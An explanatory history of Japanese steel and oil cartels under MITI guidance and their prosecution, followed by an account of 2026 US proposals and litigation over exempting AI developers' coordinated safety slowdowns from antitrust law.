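Quotas based on capacity would have given Sumitomo credit for its new furnace, but they can set off a race to build. Suppose five steelmakers can each produce 10 million tons a year and their customers want 40 million, so each has a quota of 8 million. If one expands to 15 million tons, it has 15/55 of the industry's capacity, so its quota rises to 10.9 million and the others fall to 7.3 million each. The others can recover their share only by building too. Once all five have expanded, each has a quota of 8 million again, but the plants run at 53 percent of capacity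 instead of 80 percent.

Basing quotas on past output can set off a similar race if companies expect more quotas later. Each company then has a reason to produce as much as possible in the months that may become the next base period, even at a loss, and needs enough plant to do so.

It is harder to show that quotas caused such a race in Japan. By fiscal 1966, which began in April, the industry could produce 55 million tons of steel but expected demand of only 44 million, according to Hitachi Hyoron's *圧延機* (1967), a review by a company that built rolling mills. The review reports that the steelmakers had agreed to a truce on investment, which reduced large orders. Yet Nippon Kokan and Kawasaki started two of the world's largest mills that year, and Sumitomo and Kawasaki lit new furnaces in the spring of 1967.

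The steelmakers had chosen sites for several of their new works in the early 1960s, well before the 1965 quotas. They correctly expected demand to keep growing. Iron and steel output doubled between 1966 and 1970, so much of the capacity idle in the slump was soon in use. The companies may still have built faster because they expected future talks about shares, but the timing does not prove it.

### The refusal and the coal threat

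Sumitomo apparently hoped the others would give way by the end of the year. When they had not by mid-November, it announced it would follow its own production plan. MITI told it to cut output to the level the other five wanted. Sumitomo answered that "production cutbacks should be decided strictly by agreement among the firms".

On 19 November, MITI's vice-minister, Shigeru Sahashi, announced that the ministry would limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which blast furnaces need to make iron. Sahashi, the ministry's top civil servant, believed that the government should tell industries what to do, not merely provide good conditions for business. Sumitomo said it would sue immediately if MITI tried to punish it.

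MITI had no legal penalty for ignoring a recommended cut, so it used its control over coal imports to put pressure on Sumitomo Metals. Japan had freed most of its imports by 1963, including iron ore, but importing coal still required permission. Miwa and Ramseyer explain that the government kept this control to protect coal miners, because the ruling party depended on votes from rural mining villages.

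The threat was weaker than it sounded. Sumitomo wanted to produce about 10 percent more than its quota and had two months' supply of coal in stock. If MITI allowed it only enough coal for its quota, the stock would cover the extra production for about 20 months. To exhaust the stock within six months, MITI would have had to cut the company's coal by about a third. This would have stopped Sumitomo from producing even its quota, and would have been harder to defend as a way to enforce that quota. Sumitomo also said it could import pig iron, which needed no permission.

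MITI did not carry out such a cut. It gave Sumitomo all the coal it needed for its quota, though apparently not for the extra steel it planned to make.

The national newspapers covered the dispute prominently. Yoshikawa notes that some legal commentators criticised MITI's threat as illegal. In a 1987 account that Miwa and Ramseyer dispute, the legal scholar Frank Upham describes Sumitomo as a "pariah" that the other steelmakers boycotted. In December Sumitomo's president visited the heads of the major steelmakers and promised to cooperate in future.

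### What each side conceded

By early December, MITI was willing to consider leaving exports out of the quotas. It reached an agreement with Sumitomo in mid-January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota for October to December by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry did not count the exported steel and deducted the other 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's quota for January to March.

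Sumitomo thus kept the right to make the 55,000 tons it had sold abroad, but had to make up for its excess sales at home. If it respected the reduced quota, its domestic sales over the two quarters would be no higher than the original quotas allowed. It also won a wider choice of base periods for the quotas of fiscal 1966. A growing company could benefit from this by choosing months when its newest furnace was already running.

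Japan made a little over 10 million tons of steel a quarter, so the 88,000 tons came to less than 1 percent of national output, though it was probably around 8 percent of Sumitomo's quarterly production. The other companies may have worried more about the precedent than the tonnage, because each could have found a reason to leave its own exports or its newest furnace out of the quota.

Demand for steel recovered in 1966, and Sumitomo wanted the agreed limits to end. In August, Hyuga announced that the company would not comply if the industry extended them into October. MITI ended them on 31 August, a month before they were due to expire.

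Miwa and Ramseyer treat this as a second victory for Sumitomo. Alternatively, MITI may have seen less need for the cuts as the industry recovered, since iron and steel output was 16 percent higher in 1966 than in 1965. But the industry still had far more capacity than it needed, so the recovery alone does not explain why MITI ended the limits early, only days after Hyuga's announcement.

### Did MITI win?

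Most accounts in English say that MITI's threat to restrict Sumitomo's coal made the company yield. Johnson writes that MITI held firm and won, though he mentions that Sumitomo's export quota went up. The economists Richard Caves and Masu Uekusa write that MITI actually restricted the coal. Yoshikawa also says the threat eventually forced Sumitomo to yield, but misdates the case to 1975. Upham regards the choice of base periods as a minor concession because the quotas ended in August.

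A company that expected to need permits, loans or help from MITI for many years could have good reason to avoid a public quarrel, even one it thought it could win. Some evidence supports this view. Sumitomo gave up its independent production plan and accepted a deduction for its excess domestic sales. Most of the other companies had planned to comply from the start. Johnson adds that such revolts against the government were sensational but rare.

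Sumitomo nevertheless got its main demand, the exclusion of exports, and MITI never cut Sumitomo's coal below what the quota required. This better supports the view that Sumitomo won more than it gave up. Miwa and Ramseyer are defending a larger thesis, that Japanese politicians gave officials very little power over companies, but they base their account of the dispute on newspaper reports cited by date. They also found that two earlier Western scholars, Kent Calder and John Haley, had noticed that Sumitomo expanded its capacity or its share of production despite MITI's pressure.

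Miwa and Ramseyer overstate their argument in places. They write that, to their knowledge, MITI had never before used its control of trade to enforce an unrelated policy, but it had threatened the cotton mills in this way in 1952. They reply to similar claims about cotton by saying that the law tied each mill's import allocation to its registered spindles, which left no room for favouritism. But the registration law dates from 1956, so this reply does not apply to the 1952 threat.

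Restricting imports was also a stronger threat to cotton mills than to steelmakers, because a mill could not replace its imported cotton, while a steelmaker with a large stock of coal and access to foreign pig iron could hold out much longer. MITI made no such threat against the oil refiner Idemitsu, which was defying its own industry's quotas at about the same time. The ministry pleaded and negotiated, then dropped the quotas in September 1966.

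The law gave both sides reasons to avoid a final confrontation. Upham thought Sumitomo would have had a weak case, because it could not sue until MITI refused an import application and would then have had to prove that the refusal broke a vaguely worded law. Miwa and Ramseyer answer that a company could simply ignore the guidance, which would force MITI to take a formal step that a court could review. Courts later ruled mostly against officials who used powers meant for other purposes in this way, but neither side could be sure of that outcome in 1965.

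Informal control probably worked best when companies already agreed. Yoshikawa writes that guidance to form a cartel was usually what they wanted. In those cases, guidance could help them coordinate and discourage small violations. It was much less effective against a company that could earn more outside the agreement, had enough supplies to wait, and was willing to argue in public. Okazaki, who also studied the cotton mills, takes a middle position in a broader study of Japan's industrial policy. He concludes that the policy helped the economy, partly because other groups restrained MITI when it tried to intervene too much.

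Sumitomo kept growing and had 12 percent of Japan's crude steel output by 1970. In 1966, Nagano of Fuji proposed merging the six big steelmakers into two companies, partly to produce at a more efficient scale. Yawata and Fuji merged in 1970 to form Nippon Steel, which had 35 percent of national output. Zhang considers the dispute with Sumitomo one cause of the merger. The merged company could decide how much each of its plants produced without negotiating quotas or asking a ministry to enforce them.

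## Japan's oil cartel prosecutions and the defence of ministry guidance

MITI had no statutory basis for the steel quotas that Sumitomo Metals rejected in 1965. The Petroleum Industry Act of 1962 covered oil refining, but it did not provide for company quotas either. Refiners still worked under quotas for most of the next eleven years, which their trade association usually drew up at MITI's request. In 1974 the JFTC asked prosecutors to treat these quotas, and a series of price agreements, as crimes. The defendants argued that they had done what the government wanted.

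### How refiners came to have quotas

The Tokyo High Court traced the history of the quotas in its 1980 judgment. Until 1962, MITI controlled the oil industry by rationing foreign currency. The government planned to free crude oil imports that October, and refiners were quickly building new plants. Officials feared a glut and a price war that would leave foreign-owned companies in control of the market.

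Under the new act, a company needed MITI's permission to enter refining or add major equipment. Each year the minister published a supply plan with national totals for crude oil and its products. The refiners then filed their own production plans, and the minister could recommend changes if they endangered the national plan. MITI never issued such a recommendation, and a refiner could legally have ignored one.

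For the winter half-year of 1962–63, the refiners' draft plans exceeded the supply plan for crude oil by 25 percent, partly because some companies had inflated their figures. Cuts were needed, and the minister had told parliament in spring 1962 that he wanted the industry to settle such matters through voluntary talks first. In October 1962, after the companies failed to agree on a formula, the Japan Petroleum Association adopted one from MITI. Each company's quota was based on the average of its shares of fuel sales, crude oil processed and refining capacity.

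One refiner, almost certainly Idemitsu, rebelled within a year, though the published judgment replaces company names with codes. Idemitsu had opened a large refinery in 1963, and the quotas gave it hardly any credit for the new capacity. It ignored its quota and resigned from the association that November. After MITI threatened a formal recommendation, the two sides compromised in January 1964. The company got a larger quota, and MITI took over the allocation. According to the court, MITI treated the company unfavourably when granting permits for new equipment in 1966, partly as a punishment. MITI therefore did more than plead with Idemitsu, as Miwa and Ramseyer's account of the dispute suggests.

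MITI abolished the quotas in September 1966, and the official in charge warned the companies against "underground cartel" behaviour. But the refiners' draft plans for the next half-year exceeded the supply plan by about 10 percent, and a MITI section chief asked the association's president to have the companies reduce them. Executives went from company to company with the old formula. The companies were reluctant until the executives told them that the request came from MITI.

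Demand then grew so fast that nobody needed quotas until late 1968, when the association began to allocate crude oil again. MITI officials knew about the allocations and came to rely on them in their routine work.

### The quotas of 1972 and 1973

Prosecutors charged the association over two decisions. On 31 October 1972 one of its committees divided 92.4 million kilolitres of crude oil among fourteen companies and groups for the half-year to March 1973. On 9 April 1973 it divided 87.4 million kilolitres for the following half-year. The recipients had about 97 percent of the country's refining capacity outside Okinawa.

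The first allocation took about two months of bargaining. A group of domestically owned refiners, which MITI had supported with permits and bank loans, had 18 percent of the industry's capacity but only about 13 percent of its sales. It wanted capacity to count for more in setting quotas, while the companies with the largest sales wanted it to count for less. A senior MITI official told the committee's chairman to finish by 7 October, to give capacity more weight and to raise the quotas of two small refiners. He added that the ministry could take over if the industry failed to agree. The company presidents agreed on a compromise halfway between two drafts, and the chairman reported this to MITI the same day.

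But the refiners also had their own aims, and many of them argued at their meetings that summer that the purpose of the quotas was to support market prices. Without MITI's agreement, the association based the quotas on a demand forecast one million kilolitres below the one MITI was using. It also gave each company a second, slightly higher figure "for MITI" to use in the production plan the company had to file by law. MITI's section chief accepted the lower quotas in November because the difference was small.

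A company that exceeded its quota was supposed to have the excess deducted from its next one. The association checked compliance using the monthly statistics that refiners sent to MITI. These showed the industry 1.6 million kilolitres over its limits in the winter of 1972–73, but company records that prosecutors later collected showed 5.8 million. The domestic group alone had processed 4.1 million kilolitres over its allowance, an excess of 32 percent, while the association had counted only half a million.

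Eight of the fourteen companies and groups kept within about 1 percent of their limits, so the quotas restrained many refiners. But compulsory reporting to a ministry did not expose the largest violator, because some reports were false.

MITI also undermined the quotas. In April 1973, as demand rose, it directly asked the domestic group for more output. The group said it could not offset the excess later because it was following the ministry's instructions. At a meeting in a Tokyo hotel on 1 June, the committee's chairman complained to the MITI section chief, who replied that "on the surface" the ministry had nothing to do with the industry's quotas.

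### The price agreements

The oil-exporting countries began a series of large price increases in late 1970. In February 1971 the association's sales committee decided how much Japanese companies would raise their own prices, and the JFTC took action against the association. The association argued that its decision no longer had any effect because MITI had since set price ceilings, and companies could compete below them. The Supreme Court of Japan eventually dismissed its appeal.

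MITI had told the industry to consult it before raising prices and to absorb ten US cents a barrel of the higher cost of crude. In 1971 it set a maximum increase for each product. After that it mostly let the companies draft their own proposals, which it accepted or refused. It insisted on figures for the whole industry and would not base a decision on one company's data.

Between January and November 1973, the companies' sales executives agreed five times on how much to raise the price of each product and when. MITI approved the proposals before the increases took effect. In June it asked the companies to delay one increase by a month because parliament was in session, and nearly all did.

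The executives kept the association's staff out of the meetings and took no minutes because of what had happened to the association in 1971. Two companies with foreign owners stayed away because they feared the JFTC, but the chairman told them the results of each meeting.

### The JFTC goes to the prosecutors

The JFTC had seldom won a conflict with MITI. Yoshikawa reports that journalists called its record up to 1974 a "history of humiliation". Its five commissioners were mostly former government officials, and by custom one came from MITI. When the JFTC resisted the merger of the steelmakers Yawata and Fuji in 1968, the governing party threatened to reorganise it. It could order companies to end a cartel but could not make them reverse a price increase.

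The oil crisis of late 1973 turned political opinion against the oil industry. Prices rose sharply, and detergent and toilet paper disappeared from supermarkets. Newspapers reported that the oil companies had colluded. Even MITI's vice-minister called the industry the "cause of all evils".

The JFTC had already told the oil companies to stop forming cartels, but they continued. In February 1974 it ordered twelve of them to end their price agreements and asked prosecutors to bring charges. Cartels had long been a crime under the Antimonopoly Act, but the JFTC had never before sought criminal punishment for one. Its chairman, Toshihide Takahashi, said he wanted businesses and the public to recognise that a cartel was a crime.

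| | Production case | Price case |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Allocating crude oil to refiners in October 1972 and April 1973 | Five agreements to raise prices in 1973 |
| Defendants | The association, its president and a committee chairman | Twelve companies and their sales executives |
| Tokyo High Court, 1980 | Agreement illegal, but all three acquitted | All convicted: suspended prison terms of four to ten months for the executives, and fines of 1.5 to 2.5 million yen |
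| Supreme Court, 1984 | None; the acquittals were already final | Two companies and one executive acquitted, other convictions upheld |

### Why the court acquitted the association

In the production case, the High Court held that MITI could give guidance to each company separately but could not invite companies to act together. The quotas therefore violated the Antimonopoly Act, even though MITI had wanted them.

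The court then considered whether the defendants had known that their conduct was unlawful. The association had stopped publishing some information and had told people to be careful with documents, which suggested that they had. But the history of the quotas since 1962 and MITI's constant monitoring of production suggested that they had not. The court concluded that the defendants had good reason to believe they were acting lawfully, so it could not hold them criminally responsible.

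Official encouragement without a statute may save a firm from punishment, but its agreement remains illegal. The JFTC can still order the firm to stop, customers can still sue, and the firm cannot expect a court to enforce the agreement against the other members. The defence is also hard to use again, because it depends on what the defendants reasonably believed at the time. After September 1980, a refiner could hardly claim to believe that such quotas were legal.

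An antitrust exemption would have made the agreement itself lawful, but the refiners could not cite one. The 1962 act let MITI review each company's production plan but did not exempt agreements among the companies.

### The Supreme Court's test

In February 1984 the Supreme Court of Japan ruled on the price case and gave firms a somewhat broader defence. It held that a ministry may give guidance on prices without a specific law behind it if

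- circumstances make the guidance necessary,
- the ministry uses methods that society would consider reasonable, and
- the guidance does not substantially conflict with the ultimate purpose of the Antimonopoly Act, which is to protect consumers and promote the healthy and democratic development of the economy.

If companies make an agreement in order to follow and cooperate with such guidance, the agreement is lawful even if it appears to violate the act. This defence is stronger than the association's mistaken belief because it removes the illegality itself.

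MITI's guidance passed the test because crude oil prices were rising abnormally and the ministry was trying to hold down what customers paid. The court also recognised that companies could hardly raise prices without MITI's consent, and that MITI demanded figures for the whole industry. Forbidding the companies to discuss prices at all would therefore have been too strict. They could meet, combine their figures and agree on the maximum increase they would request, as long as each remained free to decide whether to raise its prices and by how much.

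Suppose the companies ask MITI for an increase of 1,000 yen a kilolitre and it allows 800. One company may charge the full 800 more, another 500 more, and a third may keep its old price to win customers. The companies break the law if they have promised one another to raise their prices on the same day by whatever MITI allows.

The executives had agreed that no company would charge less than the upper limit MITI had set, so they were not merely cooperating with its guidance. The court relied partly on the nearly identical instructions that the companies sent to their branches right after each meeting. It did not matter that the agreement had no penalties for cheating. The crime was complete once the executives had agreed, even if no company ever raised its prices.

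The distinction may be clear in law but hard to see from market prices. If every company independently charged the maximum, customers would pay the same as under the illegal agreement. Talks about a ceiling make this more likely because they give every company the same figure to aim for. Investigators therefore need internal records, and companies in such talks would be wise to document how they set their own prices.

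In one acquittal, evidence of how the company set its prices helped the defence. The company, the smallest in the case with about 1.5 percent of the market, had attended the meetings and apparently never objected. But long-term contracts set its gasoline price, and it negotiated most other prices with four trading houses. Its increases often came a month or two late and differed from the agreed amounts, and the other companies never complained. The court thought its executive might have attended only to help prepare the request to MITI.

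Another company escaped criminal liability because it had merged into a dormant company in December 1973 to change the face value of its shares. The company that had joined the price agreements no longer legally existed, and its liability did not pass to its successor. The executive who had represented it remained guilty.

The Supreme Court never decided whether the production quotas would have passed its test, because the acquittals in that case were final. The quotas would have been harder to defend than the price ceilings, because a ceiling directly limits what customers pay, while a production quota tends to raise prices, and many refiners had said this was its purpose. But MITI's officials had asked for an allocation and supervised its details, whereas nobody at the ministry had asked the companies to raise prices together.

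### Were the prosecutions unfair?

The defendants had some reason to feel betrayed. MITI had encouraged them to agree on production levels among themselves, and it required joint figures before it would consider a price increase. In January 1964 a member of the ministry's advisory council said that the quotas did not violate the Antimonopoly Act. JFTC officials had seen that the 1962 bill conflicted with competition policy, but they considered the conflict unavoidable and raised no objection with MITI or parliament. In 1974 the JFTC asked for criminal charges, and no MITI official was among the defendants.

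Some of the companies also sued, unsuccessfully, to overturn the JFTC's order of February 1974. According to a case report from the Courts of Japan, they denied breaking the law and said they had accepted the commission's recommendation to end the agreements only because the public was condemning them as the root of all evil.

The courts gave weight to the defence of ministry guidance where it was justified. They acquitted the association and its officers, and they allowed companies to discuss a price ceiling when a ministry demanded one. No executive went to prison. The defendants in the price case had a weaker defence because they went beyond what MITI had asked for and hid their meetings from the antitrust agency, which had already acted against similar conduct. The Supreme Court found it hard to deny that they knew they were breaking the law.

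The investigation was one-sided. The Supreme Court noted that the executives' statements to prosecutors barely mentioned MITI's guidance, although other evidence clearly established it. The Court therefore did not rely on these statements alone. The two officers in the production case waited more than six years for an acquittal.

### The surcharge of 1977

The fines in the price case were small for companies of this size. If collusion added one yen a litre to its price, a company selling 5 million kilolitres a year would earn back a fine of 2.5 million yen in less than five hours.

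Consumers did not recover their losses either. Multinational Monitor's *Japanese Consumers Lose Suit Against Oil Companies, But Set Important Precedent* (1981) describes three lawsuits over the price increases of 1973 and 1974. In two of them, the courts agreed that the oil companies had formed a cartel but refused to award damages.

While the criminal cases were still in court, the JFTC campaigned for stronger powers. MITI and business groups resisted, but the governing party had only a small majority and could not hold off the opposition's demands. Parliament passed a weakened version of the JFTC's proposal in May 1977, after three years of debate.

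The most important change was a surcharge on cartels that fixed prices or affected them by limiting supply. The JFTC had to impose it even if the cartel had already ended. The basic rate was 1.5 percent of a company's sales during the cartel, but manufacturers paid 2 percent, retailers 1 percent and wholesalers 0.5 percent. The JFTC could now also demand an explanation, without proof of an agreement, if three large companies controlled more than 70 percent of a sizeable market and leading firms raised their prices by similar amounts within three months.

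The surcharge was easy to calculate but often too low to cancel a cartel's profits. Suppose a group of manufacturers raises its price from 100 to 110 and sells as much as before. Each earns 10 more per unit and pays a surcharge of 2.2, so it keeps most of the gain even if the JFTC catches every cartel. The surcharge takes away the whole gain only if the cartel raised prices by about 2 percent or less.

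It was still a considerable improvement. Takigawa (2002), in *The Prospect of Antitrust Law and Policy in the Twenty-First Century*, credits the surcharge with a crucial role in making the ban on cartels effective. The JFTC imposed surcharges of 12.6 billion yen on 175 companies in fiscal 1990 and 8.5 billion yen on 719 companies in fiscal 2000. These figures depend partly on how actively the JFTC looked for cartels, so they do not show whether collusion became more or less common.

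### Guidance after the oil cases

MITI kept using guidance but had to pay more attention to the Antimonopoly Act. Matsushita writes that after the oil cases MITI had to avoid using cartels as tools of industrial policy. Where it still wanted companies to cut back together, it had more reason to ask parliament for a statute. The special law for shrinking industries, as amended in 1983, also let MITI supervise joint sales and arrange for companies to divide up production. The JFTC could still examine these arrangements, and the two agencies agreed to settle any problems in advance.

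Yoshikawa doubted that this would restrain MITI much. Many business leaders still favoured cartels, and a committee of the governing party was considering repealing the surcharge. The surcharge survived. In later trade talks, the United States sought easier access to the Japanese market, and Japan promised to enforce the Antimonopoly Act more strictly and not to use guidance excessively. Takigawa reports that Japan also strengthened the criminal penalties and gave the JFTC more staff.

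## The 2026 proposals to exempt AI developers' safety agreements from antitrust law

In 2026, American frontier developers, which build some of the most capable AI models, began to talk about slowing down together. Several of their leaders feared that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. No statute exempted the developers from antitrust law, and they had no government request to point to, unlike the Japanese refiners in the oil cases, who could show that a ministry had asked for their production quotas.

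### Why a pause may be illegal whatever its purpose

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the U.S. Supreme Court's explanation that courts do this because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". If AI developers promised one another not to release new models for six months, they would be limiting what customers can buy, as steelmakers do with a quota.

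Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies.

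The legal risk also depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models once they hear of the failure. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause is the riskiest option because it openly limits supply. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

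A purely voluntary pause is also the least likely to last. A lasting pause needs firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, all of which a plaintiff could use to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Even a company that won such a case might regret taking part after years in court.

### From the agencies' inquiry to the July bill

In March 2026 Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC consider reissuing guidance on collaboration among competitors. By late June the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry on the subject, and several commenters asked for protection for safety work among AI developers. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but the guidelines would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

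In June the Anthropic Institute published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Such a pause would have to include well-funded developers in several countries, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

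In his own essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked instead for binding rules that would block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wrote that transparency laws and export controls on chips were not enough.

Members of Congress were already drafting an antitrust exemption. Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed one in an amendment to the annual defense bill dated 18 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted a similar amendment on 13 July (Congressional Record, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the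 bill.

On 23 July Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill in the U.S. Senate, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Latta and eight colleagues from both parties introduced a House bill of the same name that day.

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. A one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), describes "distillation" attacks, in which a foreign company sends a model huge numbers of prompts to clone its abilities cheaply. Anthropic had caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Neither this summary nor the press release from Sen. Jim Banks' office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), mentions pausing or delaying AI models, although the bill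 would allow agreements to do so.

A week later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

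### The September essay and the Buist lawsuit

On 12 September Amodei published another essay urging the whole industry to cooperate in slowing down. Because of antitrust law, he wrote, the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it did not have to take part in the companies' talks. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

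*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that, two days after the essay, Altman said the companies did not have to wait for a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an injunction, and they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

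The plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they had a legal problem, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and would not need to if the court treats the slowdown as illegal per se.

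The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove an agreement. Executives who say in public that the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised one another anything, and the statements in the two news reports do not specify which models the companies would delay or for how long. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it suggests direct contact between the companies, but the companies may have been discussing safety tests rather than release dates.

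The case also shows why a company's lawyers would be cautious. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less each month for six months. Each subscriber would have lost $12 and could claim triple that amount, or $36, so ten million subscribers could claim $360 million.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The administration also called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Investors call an advantage that keeps competitors out a moat. Law360 described the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had asked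 for a narrow waiver for certain conversations.

The House bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy (2026), a bill-tracking site, listed that referral as the bill's last action. The legal question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. The Chamber presented the choice as between existing law and clearer guidance from the agencies.

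### What the bill would allow

The Senate bill applies only to "covered" AI security risks. These are the potential for AI to

- be stolen, copied, developed or used by a hostile country such as China in a way that seriously threatens national security,
- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon,
- disrupt critical infrastructure,
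- substantially weaken people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down,
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these dangers, or
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile country.

Developers could not use the exemption to slow AI down for the sake of jobs, for example. But the list is broad, because it covers what AI could do and does not require any harm to be imminent. Developers of a model that writes good software could plausibly argue that it might help people build cyber weapons.

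Companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks, including data, software and staff, without notifying anyone. They would have to act in good faith and only to deal with a covered risk, though an "insubstantial part" could serve other purposes. A company that receives information would need reasonable internal controls on its use. If one developer warned another about a weakness in safeguards, the second could fix its own safeguards but could not pass the details to its sales team.

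The bill states that its clause on sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The summary from Schiff's office gives a similar list of conduct that stays illegal, but the list in the bill does not limit the separate clause on delays. Companies that fixed prices under cover of a delay would presumably still fail the test of exclusive purpose. It is less clear whether a boycott would fail it. Developers that agreed to deny computing power to a rival they considered reckless could argue that they were limiting the development of dangerous AI.

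The clause on delays lets companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI, again only to reduce a covered risk. Latta's June amendment had been more cautious.

| | House amendment, June | Senate bill, July |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about delays | Exchange information and assistance to coordinate them | Coordinate delays and make agreements about them |
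| Who receives notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| Who may seek an injunction | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
| When the government can defeat the exemption | It determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition | The companies cannot prove their case, or the Attorney General shows that the delay would probably increase the risks |

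Before a delay begins, the companies must give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. Unlike exporters who want a certificate of review, they need no approval. There is no waiting period, so they could start the delay the same day they send the notice. The bill does not limit how long a delay may last, require later reports, or assign any official to check whether the companies keep their promises to one another.

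The department must keep the notice secret and may use it only in connection with an injunction. Some secrecy is justified because a notice might explain how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But the secrecy also covers the scope of the restriction, so customers and smaller developers might never learn of a delay unless the companies announced it. The bill preserves their right to sue over conduct it does not exempt, but they cannot use that right if they don't know about the agreement.

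If someone sues, the companies must prove that they qualify for the exemption by showing that they more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for the permitted purpose. Under current law, a court may refuse to consider why the companies paused, but under the bill the case could depend on their reasons.

Suppose three developers postpone a model for four months because tests show it can help design a virus. They also save money on computing and keep selling their old models. These savings would not necessarily defeat the exemption, but an email in which an executive gave them as a reason for the delay might. The companies would find out whether they were protected only after someone took them to court.

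Even if the companies prove their good faith, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop them, but must show that their actions are reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A pause that let a Chinese developer take the lead might meet this test. The Attorney General has no similar power to stop an exempt pause on the grounds that it harms customers too much.

### Arguments for and against an exemption

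The companies argue that they cannot slow down one at a time. Anthropic wrote in June that a developer pausing alone would change little except which company was ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, so an agreement that companies can make in weeks may be more useful than a law that takes years.

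Developers are also often the first to notice attacks on their models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill as a way to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on such threats. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, adds that companies which can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". This case is stronger for sharing information than for delaying releases. Customers lose little when developers warn one another about fraudulent accounts, but delays make them wait longer for better products.

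Felstead wants a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation and opposes a general release from antitrust law. The AI industry is already concentrated, and Felstead thinks suspicion of agreements among competitors is well founded. The mechanism would therefore need conditions that keep companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Felstead's article appeared almost a month before the July bill and does not assess it. The bill has some such conditions, including the limited list of risks and the burden of proof. But it does not require companies to specify what would end a pause or who would settle disputes, two things Anthropic thought a credible pause needed.

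Other critics do not believe the companies' reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Such suspicion has an economic basis. Suppose four developers each spend $12 billion a year on training new models, mainly to keep up with one another. If all four agree to train half as much for a year, each saves $6 billion and loses no customers to the others. Companies that sincerely feared disaster would save as much as companies that only wanted the money, and both could send the Justice Department the same notice.

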